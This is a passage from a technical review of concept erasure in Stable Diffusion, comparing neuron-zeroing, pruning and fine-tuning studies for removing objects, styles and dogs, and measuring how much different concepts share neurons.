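Multiplying by the weight does not help if the model can draw dogs in more than one way. Suppose the dog score is

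1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

where a and b, each between 0 and 1, are the strengths of two separate routes through the network. If both are at 1, the score is 1. The gradient for a is 1 − b, which is zero, and the gradient for b is zero as well. Weight times gradient is then also zero for both. The search would rank them below any neuron that makes the fur slightly more convincing, even though zeroing both would remove the dog completely. Redundancy therefore hides the very neurons one would have to zero, and a failed ablation after a gradient search may be due to redundancy, a poor ranking, or both.

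### The salient set changes during fine-tuning

TRuST recomputes its mask after every update because, as Mansi and colleagues report, the set of salient neurons changes at each step. In their example, the number of salient neurons varies from step to step during fine-tuning with SalUn.

The set of neurons should change if dogs are stored redundantly, but it would probably change without redundancy as well. Each gradient depends on the current values of all the weights, so any training should change the set somewhat. The threshold also moves. When the largest gradients shrink, so do the mean and the standard deviation, and a neuron that was just below the threshold can end up above it even though its own gradient has stayed the same. The changing set therefore doesn't establish that the concept moves to other neurons when the first ones are suppressed.

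To test whether recomputing the mask helps, Mansi and colleagues built SalUn++, a version of SalUn that recomputes it at every step. SalUn++ needed 900 steps where SalUn needed 1,300, and did less damage to neighbouring concepts, but it took six hours instead of two. TRuST needed 60 or 100 steps, depending on which of its two training objectives they used. They credit the CLIP score with much of this advantage, but TRuST and SalUn++ also differ in how they train the selected weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the score.

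The fine-tuning experiments also provide evidence that unlearning one concept can damage similar ones. One of the two objectives in TRuST penalises the number of neurons above the threshold. Mansi and colleagues normally combine it with a preservation loss, the denoising error on 350 pictures of other things. When they left this loss out and unlearned "dog", pictures of cats also got worse, while mountains and rocks were unaffected. They show only four sample pictures, but the pattern is plausible because cats and dogs both have fur, ears and four legs, which a generator could produce using the same weights. Similarity does not explain why a portrait of a realistic man would depend on Van Gogh neurons.

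They also found that the prompts "cat" and "cat on a table" had seven concept neurons in common. This overlap isn't evidence of multiplexing, because the second prompt contains the first.

The preservation loss also seems to protect concepts it doesn't cover. In one test, Mansi and colleagues used 40 concepts for preservation and measured the effect on 40 others. The average CLIP score of those others fell only from 0.3091 to 0.3068, though one or two concepts similar to the target could have been seriously damaged without changing the average much.

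Removing Van Gogh's style by fine-tuning still did some damage when they tested it. Over 300 prompts that asked for various objects in his style, the score for the style fell from 0.883 to 0.183, while the score for the other things in the prompts fell from 0.933 to 0.817. They traced the second drop to roses, flowers, trees and similar subjects, and assumed that the model links these with Van Gogh because he painted them so often. If so, erasing a concept can harm others that appeared with it in the training pictures. This would be a different cause from unrelated concepts happening to share neurons, and it should affect sunflowers more than realistic portraits of men.

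### Explanations still open

Stable Diffusion still generated dogs after the neurons were zeroed, much as a GAN still generated conference-room chairs after ablation. The dog result has more possible explanations, because the search covered only one kind of layer and ranked neurons by gradient alone. The last row of the table concerns the Van Gogh result.

| Explanation | What it would mean | Result that would support it |
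|---|---|---|
| Spread | Many neurons each contribute a little to dogs | Dogs fade gradually as more neurons go to zero |
| Redundancy | Other neurons can produce dogs without these 14 | Dogs remain until the last route is gone, then vanish abruptly |
| Too small a set | A compact group produces dogs, but the threshold let in only part of it | A moderately larger set from the same ranking removes dogs and little else |
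| Wrong layers | Dogs depend mostly on neurons outside cross-attention | A small set in other layers removes dogs |
| Poor ranking | The important neurons are in cross-attention but have small gradients | A different 14 neurons in the same layers remove dogs |
| General damage | A style disappears whenever something disturbs the picture enough | Random neurons remove the style too |

Mansi and colleagues chose spread as the explanation for why the dogs remained, but their experiment does not favour it over the other four. They tested only one set size, one kind of layer and one way of ranking neurons, and under all five explanations the network could still generate dogs after that.

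Fine-tuning can erase objects. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to forget ten kinds of object, one at a time, and on average a classifier no longer recognised the object in 99.82 percent of the pictures. For the English springer, a breed of dog, the figure was 100 percent, although some of those pictures may have shown other dogs. Their method could adjust half the weights to any value, so the result is compatible with both spread and redundancy.

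*ConceptPrune* looked for concept neurons in the feed-forward layers. If zeroing small sets of neurons there removes objects, the choice of layer becomes a more likely reason for the failure. *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* reports that updating a single well-chosen layer removes objects as well as styles from Stable Diffusion. Changing one layer may therefore be enough to control a concept, even if the network stores it in many. But an update can redirect a layer's output, for instance from dogs to cats, and zeroing a few of the layer's neurons may not be able to do that.

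If general damage explains the loss of Van Gogh's style, we can't infer anything about how the model stores the style or the dogs from the difference between them. A fair test would have to match the amount of damage as well as the number of neurons, since zeroing 23 random neurons might hardly affect the pictures. One could zero larger and larger random sets until "Realistic Man" looks as bad as it did after the original ablation, and then check whether the model can still produce images in Van Gogh's style.

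## Larger pruning tests on styles and objects

Zeroing 14 neurons did not stop Stable Diffusion from drawing dogs. Three other research groups zeroed far more weights in the same family of models, and all three removed objects almost completely, including one breed of dog. Zeroing can therefore remove objects, so the remaining question is what the dog experiment did differently.

### How ConceptPrune chooses its weights

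In *ConceptPrune*, the researchers zero individual weights in the 16 feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, always in the second matrix, W, which compresses the layer's hidden activations. The weight W_ij carries the activation of hidden neuron j to output i, and its score is

s_ij = |W_ij| · ‖h_j‖

where ‖h_j‖ is the square root of the summed squares of the neuron's activations over all prompts and positions. A weight scores highly if it is large and its neuron is very active. The score comes from Wanda, a method that shrinks language models by zeroing the lowest-scoring weights. Here the researchers pick from the highest.

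They compute the scores for two sets of prompts. For Van Gogh, one set has 20 prompts such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh", and the other has the same 20 nouns without the style. For parachutes, "a parachute in a garden" is paired with "a garden". Both runs start from the same random noise. At a given denoising step, a weight enters the mask (the list of weights to zero) if it meets two conditions:

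- Its score on the concept prompts is in the top 2 percent of its row.
- Its score is higher on the concept prompts than on the other prompts.

Because W_ij is the same in both runs, the second condition depends only on whether hidden neuron j is more active, by however little, when the prompt names the concept. If a weight is 0.5 and its neuron's activity rises from 40 to 41, the score rises from 20 to 20.5, and the mask includes the weight if 20.5 is near the top of its row. A weight of 0.01 whose neuron rises from 5 to 50 scores only 0.5 and will probably be left out, although its neuron is far more selective.

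The researchers compute a mask for each of the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and zero every weight that appears in at least one of them. These weights stay at zero for all 50 steps. The researchers chose ten masks after comparing pictures for 1 to 15 steps. With too few steps the concept remained, and with more than ten the pictures got worse. The combined mask covers less than 3 percent of the second matrices, or about 0.12 percent of the whole model, which is roughly a million weights.

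### Results for styles and objects

The style test used five painters, with 50 prompts each that named a painting and its painter. Pruning lowered the average CLIP similarity between picture and prompt from 42.1 to 26.9. A second measure counted a success whenever the pruned model's picture matched the prompt less well than the original model's, and the success rate averaged 94 percent. Both measures can overstate how well pruning removes a style, because a picture that has lost its subject scores as badly as one that has lost its style. Removing Van Gogh's style had the lowest success rate of the five, 84 percent, so his style was not unusually easy to remove.

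Pictures for ordinary captions became slightly worse, with FID rising from 14.5 to 16.9 and similarity to the captions falling from 31.3 to 29.9. The effect on other painters is harder to interpret. After the researchers pruned Van Gogh, the other four painters averaged 30.2, compared with 26.3 when each painter's own weights were pruned. If the unpruned model's 42.1 applies to these prompts too, pruning Van Gogh did most of the damage to the other painters that pruning their own weights did. But two methods that edit or retrain weights gave similar figures, 30.3 and 28.9, so the 42.1 may not be comparable.

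For objects, the researchers used the ten classes of ImageNette, a small collection of photographs: tench (a fish), English springer, cassette player, chain saw, church, French horn, garbage truck, gas pump, golf ball and parachute. They pruned one class at a time, generated 500 pictures per class and used an image classifier, ResNet-50, to identify the object in each picture. On average, the classifier recognised the pruned object in 1.7 percent of its pictures and the other nine objects in 85.9 percent of theirs. The *ConceptPrune* preprint of 2024 reported 1.8 percent for the pruned object and 80.4 percent for the others.

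The figure for English springers was zero. But the classifier distinguishes many breeds, so a picture of some other spaniel would count as a successful removal. The researchers noticed that a few related breeds had also disappeared. The 85.9 percent cannot reflect that loss, because the springer is the only dog among the ten classes. Fewer categories closely resemble parachutes and garbage trucks, so their removal is easier to interpret.

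Two other groups later ran the method. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, pruned one object at a time in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Forget-It-All*, pruned five objects at once in version 1.5.

| Who ran ConceptPrune | Pruned objects still recognised | Other objects recognised | Other objects before pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
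| *ConceptPrune*, one at a time | 1.7% | 85.9% | – |
| Nguyen and colleagues, one at a time | 13.3% | 66.0% | 78.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, five at once | 2.7% | 52.4% | 94.3% |

Both groups found much more collateral damage. The settings may explain part of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues report that the method also requires a weight to qualify at a minimum share of the early steps, and that the paper omits this value. They set it to one half. The three evaluations also differ in other ways. Before any pruning, the classifier recognised cassette players in 7.2 percent of the pictures in one rerun and 67.6 percent in the other, so only comparisons within a study are safe.

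Both reruns reproduced the springer result, with springers still recognised in 1.0 and 0.9 percent of pictures. Results for other objects were less consistent. In the rerun by Nguyen and colleagues, gas pumps remained in 36.8 percent of pictures and parachutes in 30 percent.

### Are concept weights separate from object weights?

*ConceptPrune* claims that the weights for a concept are separate from those that generate objects. To test this, the researchers reversed the second condition and pruned high-scoring weights whose scores were lower on the Van Gogh prompts. This removed the objects and left the style, the opposite of what happened when they pruned the original set.

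The two sets are separate by construction, since no weight can meet both versions of the condition, but pruning them had opposite effects, which is more informative. Both sets consist of high-scoring weights, so it is less likely that the style disappeared merely because the network had lost important weights. However, the evidence consists of example pictures, which do not show whether the Van Gogh weights also serve other styles or subjects. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) takes the opposite view and lists this method among those that are too coarse, because one neuron may carry several concepts. The losses in the two reruns fit that view better.

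The researchers also looked for weights specific to men or women. Pruning one set changed the person's apparent gender in 87 percent of cases on average across 35 professions. Failures were more common for strongly gendered professions such as carpenter and secretary, and sometimes the person vanished from the picture. The lack-of-choice explanation for chairs in conference rooms may also apply here, since a model that has seen few female carpenters may have little to put in place of a male one.

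### Estimating what each weight contributes

Nguyen and colleagues call their own method Component Attribution for Diffusion Models, or CAD. Each weight is a component, and the aim is to predict how a score J for the concept would change if some of the weights were zero. They assume that the effects add up:

J ≈ b + α_1·m_1 + α_2·m_2 + …

where m_i is 1 if weight i is in place and 0 if it is zeroed, and α_i is the weight's contribution. One could estimate the contributions by generating pictures with many random sets of weights missing, but earlier work on image classifiers had needed 100,000 such trials to explain a single prediction. The researchers use an approximation instead:

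α_i ≈ w_i · ∂J/∂w_i

To test how well this product of weight and gradient predicts changes in J, they zeroed small random sets of weights 1,000 times and found that the predicted and actual changes correlated well. But the method zeroes the highest-ranked weights rather than random ones, and the approximation may be less accurate for those.

For removal, J is the squared difference between the model's noise predictions for the concept prompt and for an empty prompt. Zeroing weights with large positive contributions brings the two predictions together. Classifier-free guidance multiplies the difference between them, so zeroing these weights removes the difference that guidance would otherwise amplify.

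The researchers zeroed about 0.1 percent of the weights in the feed-forward layers, which I would put at no more than 150,000 weights.

Recognition of the target fell from 78.2 to 1.8 percent on average, and from 93.8 to 1.4 percent for springers. Recognition of the other nine classes fell from 78.2 to 71.2 percent. When the researchers zeroed larger shares, recognition of the other classes fell further, but mostly after the target had almost disappeared.

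Nguyen and colleagues take this as support for a localisation hypothesis: a concept depends on a small number of weights, and removing them leaves other concepts unaffected. The results fit the first claim, but the second is only roughly true, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the weights serve several concepts. The method takes the top weights from each row in every feed-forward layer, so it spreads the removal through the network by design. It therefore shows that removing a small share of the weights is enough to remove a concept, but not that the concept is localised in one place.

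The method also worked less evenly on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Nine of the ten objects fell to 6.4 percent or less, but churches fell only from 90.6 to 38 percent.

For styles, the researchers used LPIPS, a score of visual difference between two images, to measure how much the pictures changed. Across five painters, pictures in the target style changed by 0.245 on average, and pictures in the other styles by 0.112. Pictures in Van Gogh's style changed least of the five. Removing Rembrandt's style could also affect pictures in Caravaggio's, which is similar.

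### The same rankings in other layers

The dog experiment zeroed neurons in cross-attention. Both groups also tested their rankings there, so these results are the most useful comparison for explaining why the dogs remained. The *ConceptPrune* figures are averages over four objects, and the figures from Nguyen and colleagues are averages over all ten.

| Study | Layer pruned | Target still recognised | Other objects recognised |
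|---|---|---|---|
| *ConceptPrune* | Feed-forward, second matrix | 2.2% | 82.8% |
| | Feed-forward, first matrix | 32.8% | 78.5% |
| | Cross-attention, value matrix | 29.4% | 77.8% |
| | Text encoder | 24.0% | 62.9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Feed-forward | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| | Self-attention | 5.3% | 58.0% |
| | Cross-attention | 25.4% | 42.3% |
| | Residual connections | 19.0% | 20.9% |

When the second study pruned cross-attention, both problems from the earlier experiment appeared at once. The target often remained, and other objects suffered badly. Pruning the "golf ball" weights did proportionally more harm to the other nine classes, which fell from 76.2 to 44.8 percent (about two fifths), than to golf balls, which fell from 95.8 to 61.6 percent (about a third). *ConceptPrune* omits the scores for pruning the key matrices because it distorted objects and textures so visibly.

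Pruning the residual connections causes general damage, leaving the target and the other objects about equally hard to recognise. The feed-forward result is clearly different, so a general loss of quality cannot explain it.

These comparisons support "wrong layers" as an explanation for the surviving dogs, but they also differ in how many weights were pruned. *ConceptPrune* pruned the top 2 percent in each kind of layer, which is about 190,000 weights in the value matrices and roughly a million in the larger second feed-forward matrices.

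Recalculating cross-attention weights can remove an object cleanly where zeroing them does not. Nguyen and colleagues also tested UCE, a method that computes new values for these weights so that the unwanted word leads to something else. It reduced recognition of the target to 3.3 percent and left recognition of the other classes at 78.9 percent, as good as before.

### Weights that work against a concept

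Some weights have negative contributions, so zeroing them should strengthen the concept. To find them, Nguyen and colleagues used a different J, based on how well the model denoises five real photographs of the object. They then zeroed the weights with the most negative contributions.

| Object | Recognised before | Recognised after |
|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 7.2% | 27.6% |
| Chain saw | 69.0% | 98.2% |
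| Church | 76.2% | 93.8% |
| Gas pump | 79.0% | 94.6% |
| Tench | 80.4% | 93.4% |

Other classes lost between 0.4 and 4 percentage points. The same procedure for nudity raised the number of detections from 798 to 991.

The researchers describe such components as a new discovery, though *Cones* had already used weights of this kind to make a model draw a new subject. The word "suppress" may also be too strong for some of them. The classifier already recognised the five photographs, so zeroing weights to fit them may have made the model's pictures more like typical photographs in the classifier's training data. A chain saw in the middle of a plain picture is easier to recognise than one half hidden in a shed, so the classifier could recognise more chain saws after the zeroing even if the model was already drawing them.

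Zeroing negative components can make a removal fail because it raises the concept's score, which offsets the drop from zeroing positive ones. Suppose a search selects ten weights. Six of them each add 1 to the dog score, and the other four each subtract 1. Zeroing all ten lowers the score by only 2, whereas zeroing just the six positive weights would lower it by 6. Zeroing three positive weights and four negative ones would raise the score by 1, and the dogs would become more distinct.

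A search can easily mix the two kinds, as the gradient ranking in the dog experiment could. The score in *ConceptPrune* does not distinguish them either, because it uses absolute values. *ConceptPrune* still removed objects, perhaps because the helpful weights outnumbered the others or because losing so many active weights disrupted the concept.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried enlarging the negative components. Multiplying them by 1.5 changed almost nothing. Doubling them reduced recognition of the target to 3.5 percent and of the other classes to 70.6 percent, and tripling them reduced recognition of the other classes to 35.8 percent. If the effects were additive, multiplying by 1.5 should have had half the effect of doubling. A classifier's output can change abruptly while the picture changes gradually, but the jump is still a reason not to take the additive model too literally.

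### Removing ten objects at once

Deng and colleagues wanted to remove several concepts together. Their score extends the one from Wanda:

u_ij = |W_ij| · ‖x_j‖ · |cos(x_j, y_i)|

Here x_j is the activity of the input neuron and y_i that of the output. The cosine is high if the two rise and fall together, so a very active neuron scores low if its signal has little to do with the output. The researchers compare prompts such as "a golf ball on the table" and "a table", and compute

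max(0, mean with the concept − mean without it − standard deviation without it)

A tiny rise is therefore not enough. The method also combines the average strength of this response over the 50 denoising steps with the share of steps at which the weight ranks near the top. A weight that stands out at only one step would enter the combined mask in *ConceptPrune*, but it counts for little here.

When the researchers pruned every weight that appeared in any of the ten masks, picture quality fell severely. A small group of these weights responded to most or all of the objects, so the researchers kept that group and pruned the rest, less than 0.3 percent of the weights. The classifier then recognised the ten objects in 1.9 percent of pictures, down from 90.3 percent, while similarity to ordinary captions fell from 31.4 to 29.6.

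The objects disappeared even though the widely shared weights remained, so removing an object did not require zeroing every weight that responded to it. Similarly, zeroing some of the 23 Van Gogh neurons may have caused the damage to other pictures without being needed to remove the style. The filter only works with several targets, however, because a single mask cannot show which weights are shared.

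When Deng and colleagues removed five objects, their method still damaged the other five, which fell from 94.3 to 76.7 percent. This is much better than the 52.4 percent they measured for *ConceptPrune*, but the two methods differ in score, denoising steps and treatment of shared weights, so the comparison does not show which change helped most. When they removed five painters at once, CLIP similarity fell from 42.1 to 27.5.

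All these figures are a classifier's counts of what appears in the generated pictures. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes methods that destroy a concept from methods that steer the model away from it, and these counts cannot show which has happened.

### Are objects harder to remove than styles?

The three pruning studies measured objects with a classifier and styles with similarity scores, so the object and style results cannot be compared directly. *ConceptPrune* tested shares between 0.5 and 5 percent to find the best balance between removal and damage, and chose 2 percent for all five painters and for the ten objects. This hints that objects do not need much larger sets than styles, since a larger share should otherwise have worked best for them.

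Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, built a benchmark that measures the removal of styles and objects in the same way. They had reviewed the papers behind ten erasure methods, and all ten reported results for removing objects but only one for removing styles. Styles are hard to score. A classifier trained on WikiArt, a collection of real artworks, recognised the intended style in only 56.7 percent of pictures from a model trained on the same collection.

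The benchmark starts with 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object. An online service redrew every photograph in 60 styles, which gives 24,000 pictures. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these pictures and trained a classifier that recognised the styles of generated pictures with 98 percent accuracy. An erasure method then removes one style or one object, and the classifier measures how often the target is absent, how well the model still produces other concepts of the same kind, and how well it produces concepts of the other kind. After the removal of a style, for example, the second score covers the other 59 styles and the third covers the 20 objects.

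Zhang and colleagues tested nine methods and found that none was best on every measure. Their comparison appeared a few months before *ConceptPrune*, so it does not show how well zeroing would do. The benchmark is also biased, because the model learned its styles in a recent round of fine-tuning, from pictures that software had made to look uniform, but it already knew most of the objects. A style learned this way may be easier to remove than Van Gogh's, so even a consistent gap between styles and objects would not prove that objects are harder to remove in general.

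### Differences that could explain the results

In the three pruning studies, the zeroed weights are missing at every denoising step, but the researchers used different steps to choose them.

| Study | Unit | Layer | Removed | Steps used to choose | Concepts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mansi and colleagues | "Parameter", exact unit unclear | Cross-attention | 23 | Score of the generated picture | Van Gogh | Style gone, other pictures damaged |
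| Mansi and colleagues | As above | Cross-attention | 14 | As above | Dog | Dogs remain |
| *ConceptPrune* | Single weight | Feed-forward, second matrix | Under 3% of the matrices | First 10 of 50 | 5 styles, 10 objects | Styles much weaker, objects in 1.7% of pictures |
| *ConceptPrune* | Single weight | Cross-attention, value matrix | Top 2% per row | As above | 4 objects | Objects in 29.4% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Single weight | Feed-forward | 0.1% | Random steps | 10 objects | Objects in 1.8% |
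| Nguyen and colleagues | Single weight | Cross-attention | Chosen by the same ranking | Random steps | 10 objects | Objects in 25.4%, others badly damaged |
| Deng and colleagues | Single weight | Linear layers | Under 0.3% | All 50 | 10 objects at once | Objects in 1.9% |

The studies differ most in how much they removed. If the 14 dog neurons were single weights, the other studies zeroed at least several thousand times as many, and this alone could explain why the dogs remained. If the neurons were whole attention heads, the difference would be much smaller. None of these studies zeroes more and more weights from the same ranking, from a dozen up to a hundred thousand, which would show whether objects fade gradually or vanish at some point.

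The choice of layer is the best-supported explanation, since two different rankings worked well in feed-forward layers and poorly in cross-attention, but the number of weights changed along with the layer. The effect of the denoising steps can't be separated from the effect of the amount removed, because each step that *ConceptPrune* adds to its mask brings in more weights. No study in the table compares a plain gradient ranking with a weight-times-gradient ranking in the same layer and at the same number of weights, so the poor ranking also remains a possible cause.

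The targets also differ in breadth. Removing "dog", which covers hundreds of breeds and mixtures, fails if the network still produces any recognisable dog, whereas removing "English springer", a single breed, succeeds even if the network produces a cocker spaniel instead. A fair comparison would require pruning the feed-forward layers for "dog" and counting dogs of every breed.

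## Measured overlap between the neurons of different concepts

Zeroing a neuron to remove one concept can also affect other concepts that use it. Mansi and colleagues suspected this when zeroing their Van Gogh neurons spoiled "Realistic Man", but the damage could have had other causes. Other researchers have looked for shared neurons directly. Early work found single shared neurons in networks that recognise pictures, and later studies compare sets of neurons in image generators and language models.

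### One neuron for cats and cars

The best-known example of overlap is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

Olah and colleagues concluded that neuron 4e:55 does not respond to some subtle feature shared by cats and cars, such as sleekness. In feature visualization, a computer repeatedly adjusts the pixels of a picture to raise a neuron's activation, so the finished picture shows what activates it. For 4e:55, the picture contained the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Whiskers would not help activate a detector of sleekness. Such a detector should also respond to other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, which gives another way to test the idea.

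They did not find this in every neuron. Another neuron in the same network seems to respond to dog heads from any angle, and after thousands of hours of study they considered understandable neurons typical. Still, they regard neurons with several meanings as a major obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections, and zeroing it would cut them all.

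Both checks test only what the neuron is selective for, not whether the network needs it to recognise cats or cars.

### Broad neurons in CLIP

A neuron can also respond to many different pictures because it represents a single broad concept. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) reported such neurons in CLIP, which matches pictures with captions. OpenAI, which built CLIP, compared CLIP's "Spider-Man" neuron to the "Halle Berry" neuron in the human brain. According to Bau Lab's course page *Neuron Interpretation*, a neuron in the human hippocampus fired for pictures of the actress as Catwoman, drawings of her and her written name, but not for other famous actors.

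CLIP's counterpart, neuron 244, responds to photographs of Spider-Man and spiders, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to the written word "spider". *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* contrasts it with a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to people's faces but hardly to drawings of them. CLIP has no exact Jennifer Aniston neuron, but its neuron for the television series "Friends" responds to her.

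One short description covers most of what neuron 244 responds to and helps predict what else might activate it. In contrast, knowing that 4e:55 responds to cat faces gives no hint that it also responds to cars. Zeroing a broad neuron like 244 puts related concepts at risk, so someone removing Spider-Man would know to test prompts about spiders. Zeroing a neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts could damage almost anything, and a short list of control prompts may miss the damage. Cats got worse when Mansi and colleagues unlearned "dog", which fits the first pattern, while the damage to "Realistic Man" looks more like the second.

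The boundary between related and unrelated concepts is not sharp, because concepts that look unrelated may have been linked in the training data. Spider-Man does not look like a spider, but both names contain the word "spider", and CLIP learned from captions as well as pictures.

### Comparing two sets of neurons

Jaccard similarity is the usual measure of how much two concepts' sets of neurons overlap. It is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Bau and colleagues used the same ratio for pixels in GANs. Suppose a search finds 20 neurons for dogs and 20 for cats, and 8 are in both sets. Then 20 + 20 − 8 = 32 neurons are in at least one set, so the similarity is 8/32 = 0.25. If the sets shared 10 neurons, half of each, the similarity would still be only 10/30, or about 0.33.

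The score also has to be compared with the score expected by chance, which is higher in smaller layers. Two random sets of 20 neurons from a layer of 1,000 share 0.4 neurons on average, which gives a similarity of about 0.01. In a layer of 40, they share 10 on average, which gives a similarity of about 0.33.

In the example, zeroing all 20 dog neurons would also zero 8 of the 20 cat neurons. This could damage pictures of cats, depending on how well the model can draw cats without those eight. Damage is possible even when the overlap is small, because a neuron that ranks 21st for cats is outside the cat set but may still matter for drawing them. The same is true of the sparse sets in *Cones*.

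Overlap also doesn't show that a neuron does the same thing for both concepts. One neuron shared by dogs and cats might help draw fur, so zeroing it could spoil the fur of both. Another might have an activation of 3 for dogs and −3 for cats. A search that ranks neurons by absolute activation would put it in both sets, but zeroing it could make dogs and cats harder to tell apart.

### Shared modules in Stable Diffusion

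Li and colleagues measured neuron overlap in Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 40 concepts in seven categories. Their method, CeFlune, compares concept prompts with empty text, an approach borrowed from brain imaging, where researchers compare activity during a task with activity at rest. The "neurons" in this method are whole linear modules, and by Li and colleagues' figures the model has 264 of them.

They ran the model over 50 denoising steps under each condition, averaged over 60 random seeds, and recorded each module's response at every step. The response is the score of the module's output minus the score of its input, where the score of a list of numbers h is

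ψ(h) = (share of entries that are not practically zero) × (Σ|h_n| / ‖h‖)

and ‖h‖ is the square root of the summed squares. The list (3, 4) scores 7/5 = 1.4, and so does (6, 8). The list (5, 0) scores only ½ × 1 = 0.5. The score thus measures how evenly activity is spread across a module, with its overall strength divided out. If a prompt doubled every number in a module's input and output, the response would stay the same.

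A module counts as concept-responsive if its response over the 50 steps shows no significant rank correlation with its response under empty text. This criterion would miss a module whose response was higher than under empty text by a fixed amount at every step, because the two curves would still correlate perfectly. The search selected six modules for "church" and six for "parachute".

Buildings formed a visible block of relatively high similarity. Overlap varied in the other categories, and some pairs of concepts from different categories reached 0.71. If both sets in such a pair have six modules, as church and parachute do, 0.71 means they share five of seven distinct modules (5/7 = 0.714). Two random sets of six from 264 modules would share about 0.14 modules on average, so chance is very unlikely to explain this overlap.

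The six modules for "parachute" contain 11.17 million parameters, and two concepts can use entirely different outputs of the same matrix. A search for output units or single weights might then find no overlap, even though zeroing the whole module would affect both concepts.

The comparison with empty text may also raise the overlap, because a module that responds to any word could qualify for all 40 concepts. This is less likely in the pruning studies, which compared prompts with and without the concept.

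The set of neurons found for a concept is somewhat unstable. Li and colleagues repeated the search for "parachute" with fewer seeds and compared the results with the set from all 60. The average similarity was 0.20 with one seed, 0.75 with 30 and 0.83 with 50. A similarity of 0.71 between two different concepts is therefore almost as high as that between two estimates for a single concept, and the search may barely distinguish them. But 40 concepts make 780 pairs, so the highest values are weak evidence about a typical pair.

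Li and colleagues concluded that zeroing such modules could harm several concepts and that fine-tuning them was more suitable. Their comparison of the two interventions, averaged over six target concepts, agrees with this:

| Intervention on the selected modules | Pictures without the target | Similarity to ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 25.75 |
| Fine-tuning | 96.8% | 24.57 |
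| Setting weights to zero | 87.5% | 21.47 |
| Replacing outputs with those for empty text | 83.3% | 17.45 |

If the model used these modules only for the target concept, replacing their outputs with those for empty text should have barely affected ordinary captions. The large drop suggests that the model also uses them for other prompts, though some of the drop may come from a mismatch between the inserted outputs and the partly generated image. The researchers tested random sets of modules only with fine-tuning, so zeroing any six matrices of this size might have done similar damage.

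### Separating general weights from concept weights

If many neurons respond to every prompt, an obvious remedy is to remove those from the concept's set. Liao, Chen and colleagues, in *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models*, did this in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They wanted to teach the model new subjects one after another, such as a particular dog and then a particular hat, without losing the earlier ones. Their "neurons" are single weights in the key and value matrices of cross-attention. The score is the one from *ConceptPrune*, the size of the weight times the size of its input, which here is an entry of the text embedding taken over all the words in a caption. The selection has three stages:

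- A weight is a base neuron if its score passes a threshold for the caption of every photograph of the subject.
- It is a general neuron if it passes for every one of 20 varied prompts that have nothing in particular to do with the subject.
- The concept neurons are the base neurons that are not general neurons.

Liao and colleagues saw the need for the second stage when they compared the weights selected for different prompts. About 53 percent were the same whatever the prompt, and the researchers took this to mean that these weights are used for image generation in general.

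The score could produce much of this overlap by itself, because the weight is the same for every prompt. For example, if weights of 0.8 and 0.1 multiply an embedding entry that varies between 10 and 14 from prompt to prompt, the first weight scores between 8 and 11.2 and the second between 1 and 1.4. Any threshold between 1.4 and 8 always selects the first weight and never the second, even though both carry the same information about the prompt. The 53 percent is therefore weak evidence that these weights have a general function.

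The subtraction also removes only general neurons, the weights that pass for all 20 varied prompts. A weight that passes for 19 of them can still count as a concept neuron. With more prompts, fewer weights would pass for all of them, so more widely used weights would remain in the concept's set.

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the sets for different concepts may overlap. When they train a new subject, they add a penalty for changing any weight that an earlier subject also used. The penalty draws these weights towards both their previous values and their values in the original model. To test the selection and the penalty separately, they scored how well the pictures matched the photographs of the subject and how well they matched the prompt:

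| Weights trained | Penalty | Match to photographs, one subject | Match to prompt, one subject | Match to prompt, several subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, same number | Yes | 73.15 | 73.30 | 72.92 |
| Concept neurons | No | 73.06 | 74.65 | 77.02 |
| Concept neurons | Yes | 74.88 | 76.95 | 79.22 |

The selected weights did better than random ones, and protecting the shared weights also helped. The overlap therefore matters in practice, at least for training, although some of the benefit may come from keeping weights close to the original model. Liao and colleagues leave the general neurons unchanged instead of zeroing them, so the experiment does not show how pictures would change without those neurons. It does suggest sparing them during ablation, and a similar precaution worked for Deng and colleagues, who spared the weights that responded to most of their ten objects.

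### Ranges of activation in language models

Sparing shared neurons helps little if the target concept depends on them. One alternative is to zero a neuron only when its activation suggests that the target is present. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in language models with a method called NeuronLens. Here, a neuron is one of the numbers a layer outputs for a text, and a concept is the text's label, such as "sports" or "business" for a news report.

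Haider and colleagues first measured overlap by taking, for each label, the 30 percent of neurons with the highest average absolute activation. In GPT-2, an early language model, the sets for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60 percent. They call a neuron polysemantic if it is in the set for more than one concept. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires that intervening on the neuron affect both concepts. A neuron that is strongly positive for good reviews and strongly negative for bad ones would be in both sets, even though it represents a single concept, sentiment. Neurons that are highly active for every text would also be in both sets.

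The researchers then looked at how the activations of each neuron varied within a label, and found that they roughly followed a bell curve. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, they assigned the label the range

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

which covers almost 99 percent of a bell curve. Their intervention sets the neuron to zero when its activation is inside the target's range and otherwise leaves it alone.

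Suppose a neuron's activation has a mean of 2 for sports and a standard deviation of 0.4, so the sports range runs from 1 to 3. If business reports have a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation, zeroing the sports range affects fewer than 1 percent of them. If business reports have a mean of 3 instead, zeroing that range affects half of them.

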